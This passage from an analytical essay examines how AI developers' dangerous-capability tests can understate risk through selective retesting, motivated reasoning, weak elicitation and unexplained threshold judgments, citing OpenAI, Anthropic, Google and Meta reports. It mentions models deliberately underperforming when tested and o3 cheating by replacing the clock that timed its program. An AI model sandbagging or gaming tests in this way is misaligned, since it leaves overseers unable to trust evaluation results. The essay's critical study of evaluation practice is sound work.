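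Kaur suggests measuring how good the testers are by first having them try their methods on a model known to have the ability. Suppose their whole procedure flags 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One clean run then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 ordinary test prompts would in one of Kaur's examples. This seems a better use of money than a longer list of questions. But a new model may need different elicitation from the reference model, or may deliberately underperform when it recognizes a test. Either would make the result too optimistic.

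### Retesting only the unwelcome results

Suppose a test detects a real capability 80% of the time. A developer accepts any negative result but repeats the test after a positive one, and concludes that the model has the capability only if the second result is also positive. If the runs are independent, the developer will catch a real capability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Requiring a third positive result lowers this to 51%.

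| Rule for conceding | Real capability caught | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One test, positive | 80% | 5% |
| Two positives in a row | 64% | 0.25% |
| Three positives in a row | 51% | about 0.01% |
| Retest negatives instead; one positive is enough | 96% | about 10% |

Each retest is easy to defend, because if only 2% of models like this one have the capability, three out of four positive results on a single test will be false alarms. The mistake is to treat a negative retest as showing that the model lacks the capability. After one positive result and one negative, the probability that the model has it is about 6%, three times the probability before testing. With the invented costs above, the company would still do best to deny the capability, while the public would want it to concede.

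Negative results sometimes need checking too, because a single negative reduces the probability only from 2% to about 0.4%, which is still twice the public's threshold. A developer that wants to know the truth would retest some negatives, or at least decide before seeing any results how many positives it needs.

In real tests, if one run misses a capability because of a broken tool, a second run with the same tool will probably miss it too. If the first run succeeds, the second is more likely to succeed than the table implies. Retesting positives would then do less damage, but retesting negatives would also help less. The bias from selective retesting can also arise without a formal test, for instance if a company questions only the staff who gave the unwelcome answer in a survey. Anthropic's follow-ups to one of its own surveys raised this concern.

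### Experiments on unwelcome answers

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) tested whether people scrutinise unwelcome results more than welcome ones. They told participants that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it would change colour, but the strip was ordinary paper and never did. People who believed that an unchanged strip meant illness waited longer before accepting the result, and were more likely to retest themselves, than people who believed it meant good health. The psychologist Dan Gilbert later described the experiment in a newspaper article, which Decision Science News excerpted in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

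Ditto and Lopez found something similar when people judged another student's intelligence from a stack of cards. People who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something favourable, according to Decision Science News, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. The bias came from when they stopped looking, so it could arise even if they read every card correctly.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed a large body of such research and proposed that people who want a particular conclusion search their memories and choose rules of reasoning that support it, without noticing that they would have chosen differently if they had wanted the opposite. She argued that they also want to be able to justify the conclusion to a neutral observer, which limits how much the wish can bias them. In one experiment she discusses, people had to tell someone that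 a dull task was very enjoyable. Afterwards they rated it at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, which was higher than the −0.45 it would otherwise have received but well below what they had told the other person. If developers behave similarly, a stake in the answer should affect their judgement most when a model is close to a threshold, and little when the model has obviously succeeded.

Some parts of Kunda's account have more support than others. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, consider biased evaluation of evidence the clearest example of motivated reasoning, and cite a meta-analysis and recent experiments in support. The evidence for selective memory is weaker, with an effect that is small on average and varies considerably between studies. Psychologists also disagree about whether people really update their beliefs more readily on good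 news than on bad, or whether the design of the experiments only makes it look that way.

People's wishes are hard to separate from their prior beliefs. Edwards and Smith (1996) described it as widely accepted that people scrutinize arguments more closely when those arguments contradict what they already believe. A tester who sincerely expects a model to be weak may therefore recheck a high score without any financial motive. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a recent experiment that tried to measure both influences. Participants reported whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the quality of a fictitious study, with its results hidden from some of them. Wishes and prior beliefs both contributed to the bias. This makes it hard to infer a motive from an AI developer's behaviour, because the company usually expects the answer it wants.

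### From auditors to AI developers

Auditors are a closer comparison, since they make technical judgements about companies that pay them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company under review had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. When the auditors had to work out the right figures themselves, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

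An eight-point gap in one experiment of this size is modest evidence. But the auditors had little reason to favour an imaginary client, and good reason to be careful. The consent form mentioned auditor bias, and the auditors had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

The same researchers then ran two experiments with 112 paid volunteers each. Some volunteers advised the buyer of a fictional company and others advised the seller. Afterwards, each privately estimated the company's value and earned extra money if the estimate was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had chosen. In the first of these, sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The gap was smaller but still clear in the second, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

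The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but underestimated how much. In the first experiment, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, when those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. Paying advisers according to their client's success made no significant difference, and those on a fixed fee were biased too. An AI company therefore can't assume that its testers are impartial just because their pay doesn't depend on the launch. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals at real audit firms were often unaware of how far conflicts of interest had compromised them.

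None of these experiments involved AI developers, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to AI companies. The volunteers faced no lawsuit or public embarrassment if they were wrong, as Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman acknowledge, whereas a developer risks both. A developer also has reviewers who can disagree with one another, including safety staff who may hope to find a danger that others missed. But other differences could make the bias stronger. The stakes are far larger than a few dollars, employees work together for years, and test results are often ambiguous, which is when Hutmacher and colleagues consider motivated reasoning especially common. The bias seems likely to exist in AI companies, but its size could be very different.

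Review may help less if testers learn about it late. Kunda describes experiments in which people judged evidence more carefully if they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their conclusions. Telling them after they had seen the evidence, but before they gave their judgement, had no effect. If a developer's testers find out only after seeing the results that outsiders will question them, they may defend their conclusion better without making it more accurate.

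## Testing effort: how weak elicitation lowers the measured capability

A model's score on a capability test depends partly on elicitation, which includes the tools and prompts the testers choose and the number of attempts they allow. Testers who put little effort into elicitation will usually get a lower score, which makes it easier for the company to conclude that the model can't do serious harm.

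### What each choice does to a score

A model that refuses to answer a question scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. When OpenAI tested o3 in April 2025, the version it planned to release consistently refused the planning steps in a set of long questions about biological threats. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer even unsafe requests, scored above 20% in every category. Attackers often find ways around refusals, so the helpful-only score better indicates what help they could get from the model.

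Tools help with only some tasks. Web browsing gave o3 a 7% uplift on questions about obscure laboratory know-how but did not help the smaller o4-mini. Testers sometimes withhold a tool for good reasons. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* explains that Google allowed no internet access in a test of AI research skills, for security reasons, and so had to drop two of the seven tasks.

Developing prompts and scaffolding takes a lot of staff time, because someone has to find out why the model failed. It may have misjudged how long a command would run, put the answer in the wrong format or given up too soon. A real user could fix such problems. When testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic reviewed failed attempts and rewrote the prompts to address them. It also experimented with external memory and having the model reflect on its own work.

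Weak elicitation can also lead developers to skip harder tests. Anthropic planned to give Claude 3.7 Sonnet the hardest hacking challenges only if it did well across several kinds of medium ones, or if experts thought it would make unsophisticated attackers significantly more capable. The model solved 4 of 13 medium challenges, so Anthropic skipped the hardest. If better scaffolding would have changed the medium result, Anthropic missed the chance to learn how the model would do on the hardest challenges.

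### Counting attempts

Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of its attempts. If the testers give it one try, or average over many tries, its expected score is 10%. If they give it ten tries and count any success, its expected score is about 65%, because the chance that all ten tries fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Anthropic once planned to use the ten-try rule for tests of autonomous work. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily to reach a much higher rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic instead required an average pass rate above 50% on 42 software problems. The model solved an average of 9.65 problems, or 23%. Anthropic did not explain the change when it described the test, but an average does fit its threshold, because the threshold concerned work that a model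 could do "reliably".

Outsiders would need the results for each problem, not just the average, to work out how the model would have done under the old rule. If it had a 23% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 93% of them in ten tries. If it solved the same ten problems every time and never any others, extra tries would have made no difference. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between.

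A developer can make up for the leniency of averaging by setting a lower pass mark. In a task about removing duplicates from a dataset, Anthropic set the mark at success in 20% of trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30, or 13%. At that rate, someone who ran the model ten times would have about a 76% chance of at least one success. At the 20% pass mark, the chance would be 89%, so the lower mark made up for most of the effect of averaging.

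Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes most sense when the user can tell which attempt worked. A hacker attacking a copy of some software on his own computer can see this at once, but a novice with ten versions of a laboratory protocol can't easily try them all. In their 2025 hacking tests, Anthropic allowed 5 to 30 attempts, OpenAI 12 and Google 10 to 50. But *AI companies’ eval reports* criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing only one attempt at AI research tasks, since a researcher can often run a model several times and keep the best result.

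Giving models different numbers of attempts can also distort comparisons between them. On one set of hacking challenges, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and its other models 10 to 30. Some of the newer model's improvement may therefore have come from the extra attempts.

### Three disputed scores

Two of the best-known discrepancies involve RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks that METR designed to take human experts several hours each. The score is (y − s)/(r − s), where y is the model's result, s is the result of a poor starting solution and r is the result of a good human solution. A model that makes no progress scores 0, and one that matches the human solution scores 1.

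The other discrepancy involves Meta's hacking benchmark, CyberSecEval 2. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, repeated two of its tests with better scaffolding. The table gives the lower and higher scores in each case, including the rescored result in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
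| Four RE-Bench tasks | 0.24, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025) | 0.51, the older Claude 3.6 Sonnet (METR, earlier) |
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | 5% (Meta, 2024) | 100% (Glazunov and Brand, June 2024) |
| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption | 24% (Meta, 2024) | 76% (Glazunov and Brand, June 2024) |
| RE-Bench | About 0.15 (Google, original count) | 0.73, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, May 2025) |

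The Anthropic case is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic got 0.21 when it ran the older model itself, so the newer model seemed only 0.03 better. METR's score for the older model was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because their infrastructure differed, and said it hoped to reduce those differences in future. *AI companies' eval reports* assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but concedes that there might be a good reason and asks the company to explain.

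Part of the gap may come from how the two organisations counted attempts. METR's original method takes the best result from several runs, according to Google. Anthropic published an average score and a chart of the middle range of trials that hadn't failed outright, so its figure seems to describe a typical run. If so, Anthropic's scaffolding may have been better than the comparison suggests. Either way, a determined user could probably have got the model to score well above 0.24. Newer models have since scored far higher. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 97%, though it scores each task as pass or fail, so the figure isn't comparable with those from 2025.

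Glazunov and Brand made a much larger difference in the Meta case, mainly by letting the model reason step by step and use tools. Barnett and Thiergart cited their scaffolding, Naptime, as evidence that tests can't set an upper bound on capability. But Glazunov and Brand tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* notes. Their result shows that Meta's method was weak, but not how far Meta had underestimated its own models.

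Meta may still have been right that the models of the time weren't dangerous. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact. Meta's mistake was to rely on scores that couldn't support that conclusion.

Google's change is the easiest to explain, because Google revised its own number. *AI companies’ eval reports* says that Google originally counted a single attempt, and puts the revised score at about 0.72. In its later technical report, Google describes giving the model 32 hours in total, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and scoring the best run. For one task, in which the model can't see its own score, Google used the average instead, since the model couldn't have identified its best attempt. This seems a sensible way to count, and Google also used METR's scaffolding with few changes.

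Google corrected the score upwards, which is some evidence that it was not deliberately trying to keep the score low. But the correction had little consequence for Google, because the new score was still below the level at which the company would have had to respond, so its determination stayed the same.

### Shorter testing periods

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The word "reckless" in that headline came from a current tester. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with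 the matter. All three articles retell the Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate it.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, disputed the criticism, saying the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Automation could justify some of the reduction in testing time, since a computer can run a finished set of questions quickly. It helps less with elicitation, where testers have to read failed attempts, change the scaffolding and run the test again, often several times.

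When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it found no sign that the model was more capable than the best public model, but it "could not confidently upper-bound" o1-preview's capabilities. A little work on the scaffolding had improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With more time, METR would probably have recorded a higher score.

METR had three weeks to test o3 before its release, The Decoder reported, which is longer than the few days in the Financial Times report but far less than the six months for GPT-4. METR spent some of its effort checking whether high scores were real. In roughly 1 to 2% of attempts, o3 tried to cheat, for example by replacing the clock that timed its program to make the program appear very fast. METR counted successful cheating as a failure, according to OpenAI, and estimated that o3 could complete half of the tasks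 that take a person about an hour and a half. A rushed tester might miss such cheating and record too high a score, so a short testing period doesn't always produce an underestimate.

OpenAI can give testers more time without delaying a launch if they start on an unfinished model. In a later account of its outside testing, OpenAI describes giving testers early versions, including some with fewer safeguards. But the finished model may be more capable than the one they tested.

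### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made a much greater effort in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and OpenAI can't withdraw it after release. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

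They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train this one further. They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable.

For biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist questions to practise on. Early experiments suggested that it lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

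Retraining made a large difference on some tests. The version for release scored zero on long questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer them, but the retrained version beat the expert score of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three, but about the same on average across a set of outside tests.

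For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and blocked websites that contained the answers. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated company networks, neither the model nor o3 succeeded at anything without hints. Imitating successful solutions, or choosing the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. Many failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up early, which the training did little to fix.

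Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that so many failures would deter someone trying to stay hidden in a live system. The number of attempts testers should allow therefore depends on the kind of attack they are testing for.

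Even this effort used basic scaffolding, and its training examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues also didn't retrain the rival open models they used for comparison, so they probably underestimated those models. This error was on the cautious side, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to what was already available.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. According to METR's own count, OpenAI acted on five of the seven recommendations about elicitation, including all four urgent ones, but on only two of the six about adding tests. OpenAI had asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It also had the right to approve METR's published account and made METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, although METR kept its conclusions.

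Developers don't need to go this far with every model. Most attackers can't retrain a model that runs only on the company's servers, unless they steal its files or the company sells retraining as a service. But Wallace and colleagues show what a developer can do when it takes a capable attacker seriously. They also make a low score more convincing by trying several ways to raise it, most of which made little difference in hacking.

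### Low effort or low skill

Testers may score a model too low because they don't know a better method, or because they know one and don't use it. A financial stake in the result is a likelier explanation in the second case. The company also has some control over its testers' skill. If it knows that outsiders get better results and doesn't ask them for help, the low score is partly due to a lack of effort.

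Comparing safety tests with product tests can help to show whether weak elicitation comes from a lack of skill or a lack of effort. If a company uses better scaffolding to advertise a model's coding ability than to test whether the model is dangerous, it clearly has the skill. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported a coding score based on generating several solutions and having the model choose among them. Its hacking tests used what Google calls "a simple harness", which looks like weaker effort, but they counted a task as solved if any of 10 to 50 attempts succeeded. That scoring is at least as generous as letting the model choose. A fair comparison has to consider both the scaffolding and how successes are counted.

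Seeing how the score changed as the testers worked would also help. If it was still rising when they stopped, they needed more time. If it had levelled off and outsiders later raised it with a new technique, lack of skill is more likely. METR asked OpenAI to plot how gpt-oss's scores changed with more computing effort. In one plot, Wallace and colleagues showed that letting many copies of the model vote on an answer didn't improve its biology scores. Kaur suggests trying the testers' methods on a model known to have the ability, which would measure their skill more directly.

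A developer's response to a better method is also evidence of how much effort it puts into testing. After the Naptime results, Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation in CyberSecEval 3, the next version of its benchmark, but kept the same approach. Because Meta almost certainly knew about the problem by then, this is better evidence of low effort than the original 5%, though it doesn't show whether Meta was protecting a conclusion or didn't think the extra work was worthwhile.

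Some system cards from 2026 include checks for deliberate underperformance by the model, which can lead even skilled testers to record too low a score. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had another model look for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and unhelpful answers. The sample included transcripts from unfinished versions of the model and from a helpful-only version. Such a check can reveal that a model wasn't cooperating, but even a fully cooperative model will score too low if its testers give it poor tools or too few attempts.

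## Contested readings of test results in 2024 and 2025

Critics also disputed some findings of inability for reasons other than weak elicitation. Between September 2024 and June 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported that several models had scored high on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, in some cases higher than human experts. The companies still concluded that the models were below the threshold, and critics who accepted the scores couldn't see how the companies had reached that conclusion.

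### o1-preview and the unfinished laboratory test

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, its framework rated a model "medium" risk if it meaningfully helped existing experts create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and "high" risk if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to do so. A "high" rating would have blocked the release until OpenAI had added safeguards. OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium", arguing that making such a weapon "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

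OpenAI was developing a laboratory test of those skills with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before the test was finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) that these tests could support OpenAI's conclusion only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly failed them.

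On ProtocolQA, a test of identifying what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, o1-preview scored 81%. Experts with access to Google had scored about 79%, a figure OpenAI left out. On a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in published papers, a near-final version scored 69%, and OpenAI gave no human score. The model did clearly worse than experts only on Cloning Scenarios, a test about cutting and joining DNA, where it scored 39%, experts scored 60%, and random guessing would have scored 20%.

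Righetti pointed out that the experts, unlike the model, had used specialised DNA software for the cloning test. The US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview such software and found no clear effect on its cloning score, so this difference matters less than it seems. His more serious doubt is that a model could fail the test and still be useful to a novice. The test's designers wrote it for professional researchers, and some weapons require no cloning.

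He also questioned whether a model's score when working alone shows what a novice could do with it. On an earlier set of long biology questions, novices scored 20 to 30% with the internet and 50 to 70% with GPT-4o, although OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored about zero. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring in between.

Righetti did not claim that o1-preview was a "high" risk. He couldn't tell from the published results, and doubted that OpenAI could either.

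### "On the cusp" in biology

In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated it "medium" in biology but warned that several tests put the company's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In April OpenAI used the same words about o3, which it placed below the High threshold.

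| Test | Human score | Deep Research (February) | o3 (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 40% average | 55%; 62% without safety training | 59% |
| Finding errors in protocols, written answers | 42% median expert; 54% expert consensus | 28% | Best version above 42%; all versions below 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% expert consensus | 72% | Above 63%, but not above 80% |

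The tacit-knowledge row partly answers Righetti's question about o1-preview. If OpenAI did not change the questions, the model's score of 69% was higher than those of at least four in five of the experts.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025) argued that o3 matched or substantially beat the experts on all three tests. The claim is true for virology. For tacit knowledge, it depends on whether o3 is compared with a strong individual or with the experts' consensus. The claim is too strong for protocol errors, because only one version of o3, which had web access and no training to refuse, beat even the median expert.

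His main complaint was that OpenAI never explained why these scores meant that o3 was not dangerous, and he was right. OpenAI said that o3 could help experts plan a biological attack, but that the risk was limited because experts already know a great deal. This reasoning applies to experts, but the High threshold concerns novices. OpenAI had said slightly more about Deep Research. Outside experts who had tried it briefly judged that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat, but this does not rule out Deep Research giving novices substantial help.

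OpenAI's best score on protocol errors rose from well below the median expert in February to above it in April, yet the company described its models as "on the cusp" both times. The single-answer format of the virology test also obscured some of the improvement. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer, but o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when they had to pick every correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, recommended the harder format only after the o3 launch, so OpenAI can't be blamed for using the easier one.

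In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems told Axios that he expected some of o3's successors to reach High. The following month, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence. Yet *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that the agent performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as o3, which the company had judged to be below High in April. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards in the meantime, which probably made it easier to concede that a model might be High.

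### High scores in hacking

Deep Research solved 70% of OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges when it had web access and twelve attempts at each. OpenAI rated it a "medium" cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level, and said it fell short of "high" even on the most generous count. Stein-Perlman objected because OpenAI didn't publish the score needed for a "high" rating.

The 70% overstates the model's skill because the model sometimes found published solutions to the challenges online. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the success rate for a single attempt at the professional challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, and web access no longer made a measurable difference. The model's 47% over twelve attempts without browsing is therefore a fairer figure. Stein-Perlman describes the 70% as a score without internet access, but he may have been referring to a research version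 that OpenAI had adjusted to do better offline.

OpenAI also argued that such challenges are easier than real attacks because the solver knows that a flaw exists, gets a hint and has one well-defined task, whereas a real attacker has to combine several flaws and avoid detection. This argument is more convincing because OpenAI then built a more realistic test instead of simply dismissing the high score.

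In the new test, a model had to break into simulated computer networks. By April, o3 could solve 59% of the professional challenges without browsing, but it couldn't complete either of two network scenarios unless OpenAI gave it code containing part of the solution. One of these was deliberately simple, with two machines and a password stored in an unprotected file. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, found that o3 solved none of its four hard challenges and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. These results support a "no" much better than the evidence OpenAI had offered in biology. But OpenAI said only that o3 had not "sufficiently" succeeded in the professional challenges, and didn't say how much success would have been enough.

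Anthropic's conclusion in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 did not have dangerous cyber capabilities is harder to follow. Its policy had no formal threshold for cyber abilities, but it named two groups of network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk. In one group, Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of the four. For the other group, three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had generally done better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three. As Stein-Perlman noticed, the older model had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 must have done well on one of Anthropic's key indicators.

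Anthropic did explain why it used another set of challenges, which tested whether a model could exploit flaws in programs. It reasoned that a model without these skills was unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to help experts much. It is therefore reassuring when a model fails these challenges, but if a model does well, a company needs another argument to rule out danger.

One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released with Opus 4, could find previously unknown flaws in real software, and that he was already reporting some. He gave no details, and finding such a flaw falls far short of causing a catastrophe, so his experience doesn't show that Anthropic's conclusion was wrong.

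### Gemini 2.5 Pro

A model would reach Google's threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help an attacker with few resources cause mass casualties. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the threshold because the model did not "consistently or completely" help people through the most difficult stages. This is a high bar, since a model that helped with most of those stages most of the time would still be below it.

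Google's published evidence consisted of scores on six multiple-choice tests. The company also mentioned open-ended probing by experts but gave no results. It compared the scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better but not whether it was capable enough to be dangerous.

Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the other three. The comparison is unfair to the experts on at least one test, virology, which they took in a harder format. But their scores make Google's conclusion look much less obvious than its own chart did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats a score below that of experts as a natural basis for ruling out danger, and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't clearly score below them on any test.

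### Claude Sonnet 4 and a test that lost its warning

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The company gave Opus 4 its ASL-3 protections but concluded that Sonnet 4 was still below the threshold for biological weapons.

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, a set of study notes, people without a model scored 25% and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. The ratio for Sonnet 4 was 1.70. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 and judged Opus 4 too close to it.

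There was therefore a real difference between the two models, but the trial may have been too imprecise to show that Sonnet 4 was safely below the threshold. The notes give a margin of 13 percentage points on the scores for the control group and for Opus 4. If this is the margin of error and it also applies to Sonnet 4, whose users must have scored about 43%, the true scores could be 18% without a model and 50% with Sonnet 4, a ratio of about 2.8.

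Stein-Perlman called this threshold and another one absurd. He also complained that Anthropic didn't say which of its many biology tests the determination depended on. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. He replied that it could still be dangerous.

He also found a problem with Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, DNA sequences, cloning and scientific figures. In February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic called its version of the test saturated and said it no longer considered it "a valid rule-out evaluation". Three months later, it reported that the Claude 4 models were below the test's threshold, without mentioning the warning.

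If the test could not rule out danger in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it should not have ruled it out in more capable models unless Anthropic had changed the test. The company may have had a good reason to drop the warning, and Stein-Perlman allows that some such changes could be justified. It may also have given LAB-Bench no weight in its determination. Readers could not check because Anthropic didn't say which tests mattered.

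### No result named in advance

These companies said their models were below the threshold, but none had said publicly beforehand what combination of results would have led it to conclude otherwise. Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They found that none of the reports included concrete conditions under which its conclusion would have been wrong. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any disagreements before publishing.

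The companies may still have had such conditions internally. OpenAI sets marks for its tests in advance but keeps them private. Anthropic publishes a threshold for each of many tests but doesn't explain how they combine. Opus 4 scored below Anthropic's published figure of 2.8, but Anthropic used its discretion to apply the stronger protections anyway, as a precaution.

Reed and colleagues accept that a company may reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence together, because nobody yet knows how much each test should count. They suggest that the company publish examples of results that would raise its estimate of the risk, without committing to raise it automatically if those results appear. The company could then change its mind after seeing the results, but would have to explain why.

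Stein-Perlman thought it should be easy to explain how results led to a conclusion and what would change that conclusion. He thought better elicitation and outside accountability would take more effort. But he admitted that he wasn't sure such tests mattered and didn't expect their results to affect companies' decisions much.

### The case that tests overstate real-world help

The best defence of the companies is that most of these tests measure knowledge and short tasks, while causing a disaster takes weeks of practical work. A novice may get a correct answer from a model and still contaminate cells, order the wrong reagent or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. One reader made a similar point to Stein-Perlman, attributing much of the difference between test scores and practical usefulness to models' limited memory and inability to keep learning. He therefore thought Anthropic's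 high thresholds were defensible, although he couldn't see why it considered Opus 4 potentially dangerous and Sonnet 4 not.

Epoch AI estimated in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that multiple-choice and other automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google's. It concluded that models quickly saturate such tests and that the implications for real risk are uncertain.

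If this is right, a company can reasonably refuse to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it can't use the score as evidence of safety either. It then needs evidence about practical work, which OpenAI lacked when it released o1-preview.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the defence directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Righetti was one of the senior researchers on the trial.

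The models available included o3, Gemini 2.5, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and newer Anthropic and OpenAI releases were added during the trial. The companies' misuse filters were off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. The virus, an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein, stood in for a dangerous one. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

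The main measure that Hong and colleagues registered in advance was the share of people who completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

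The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

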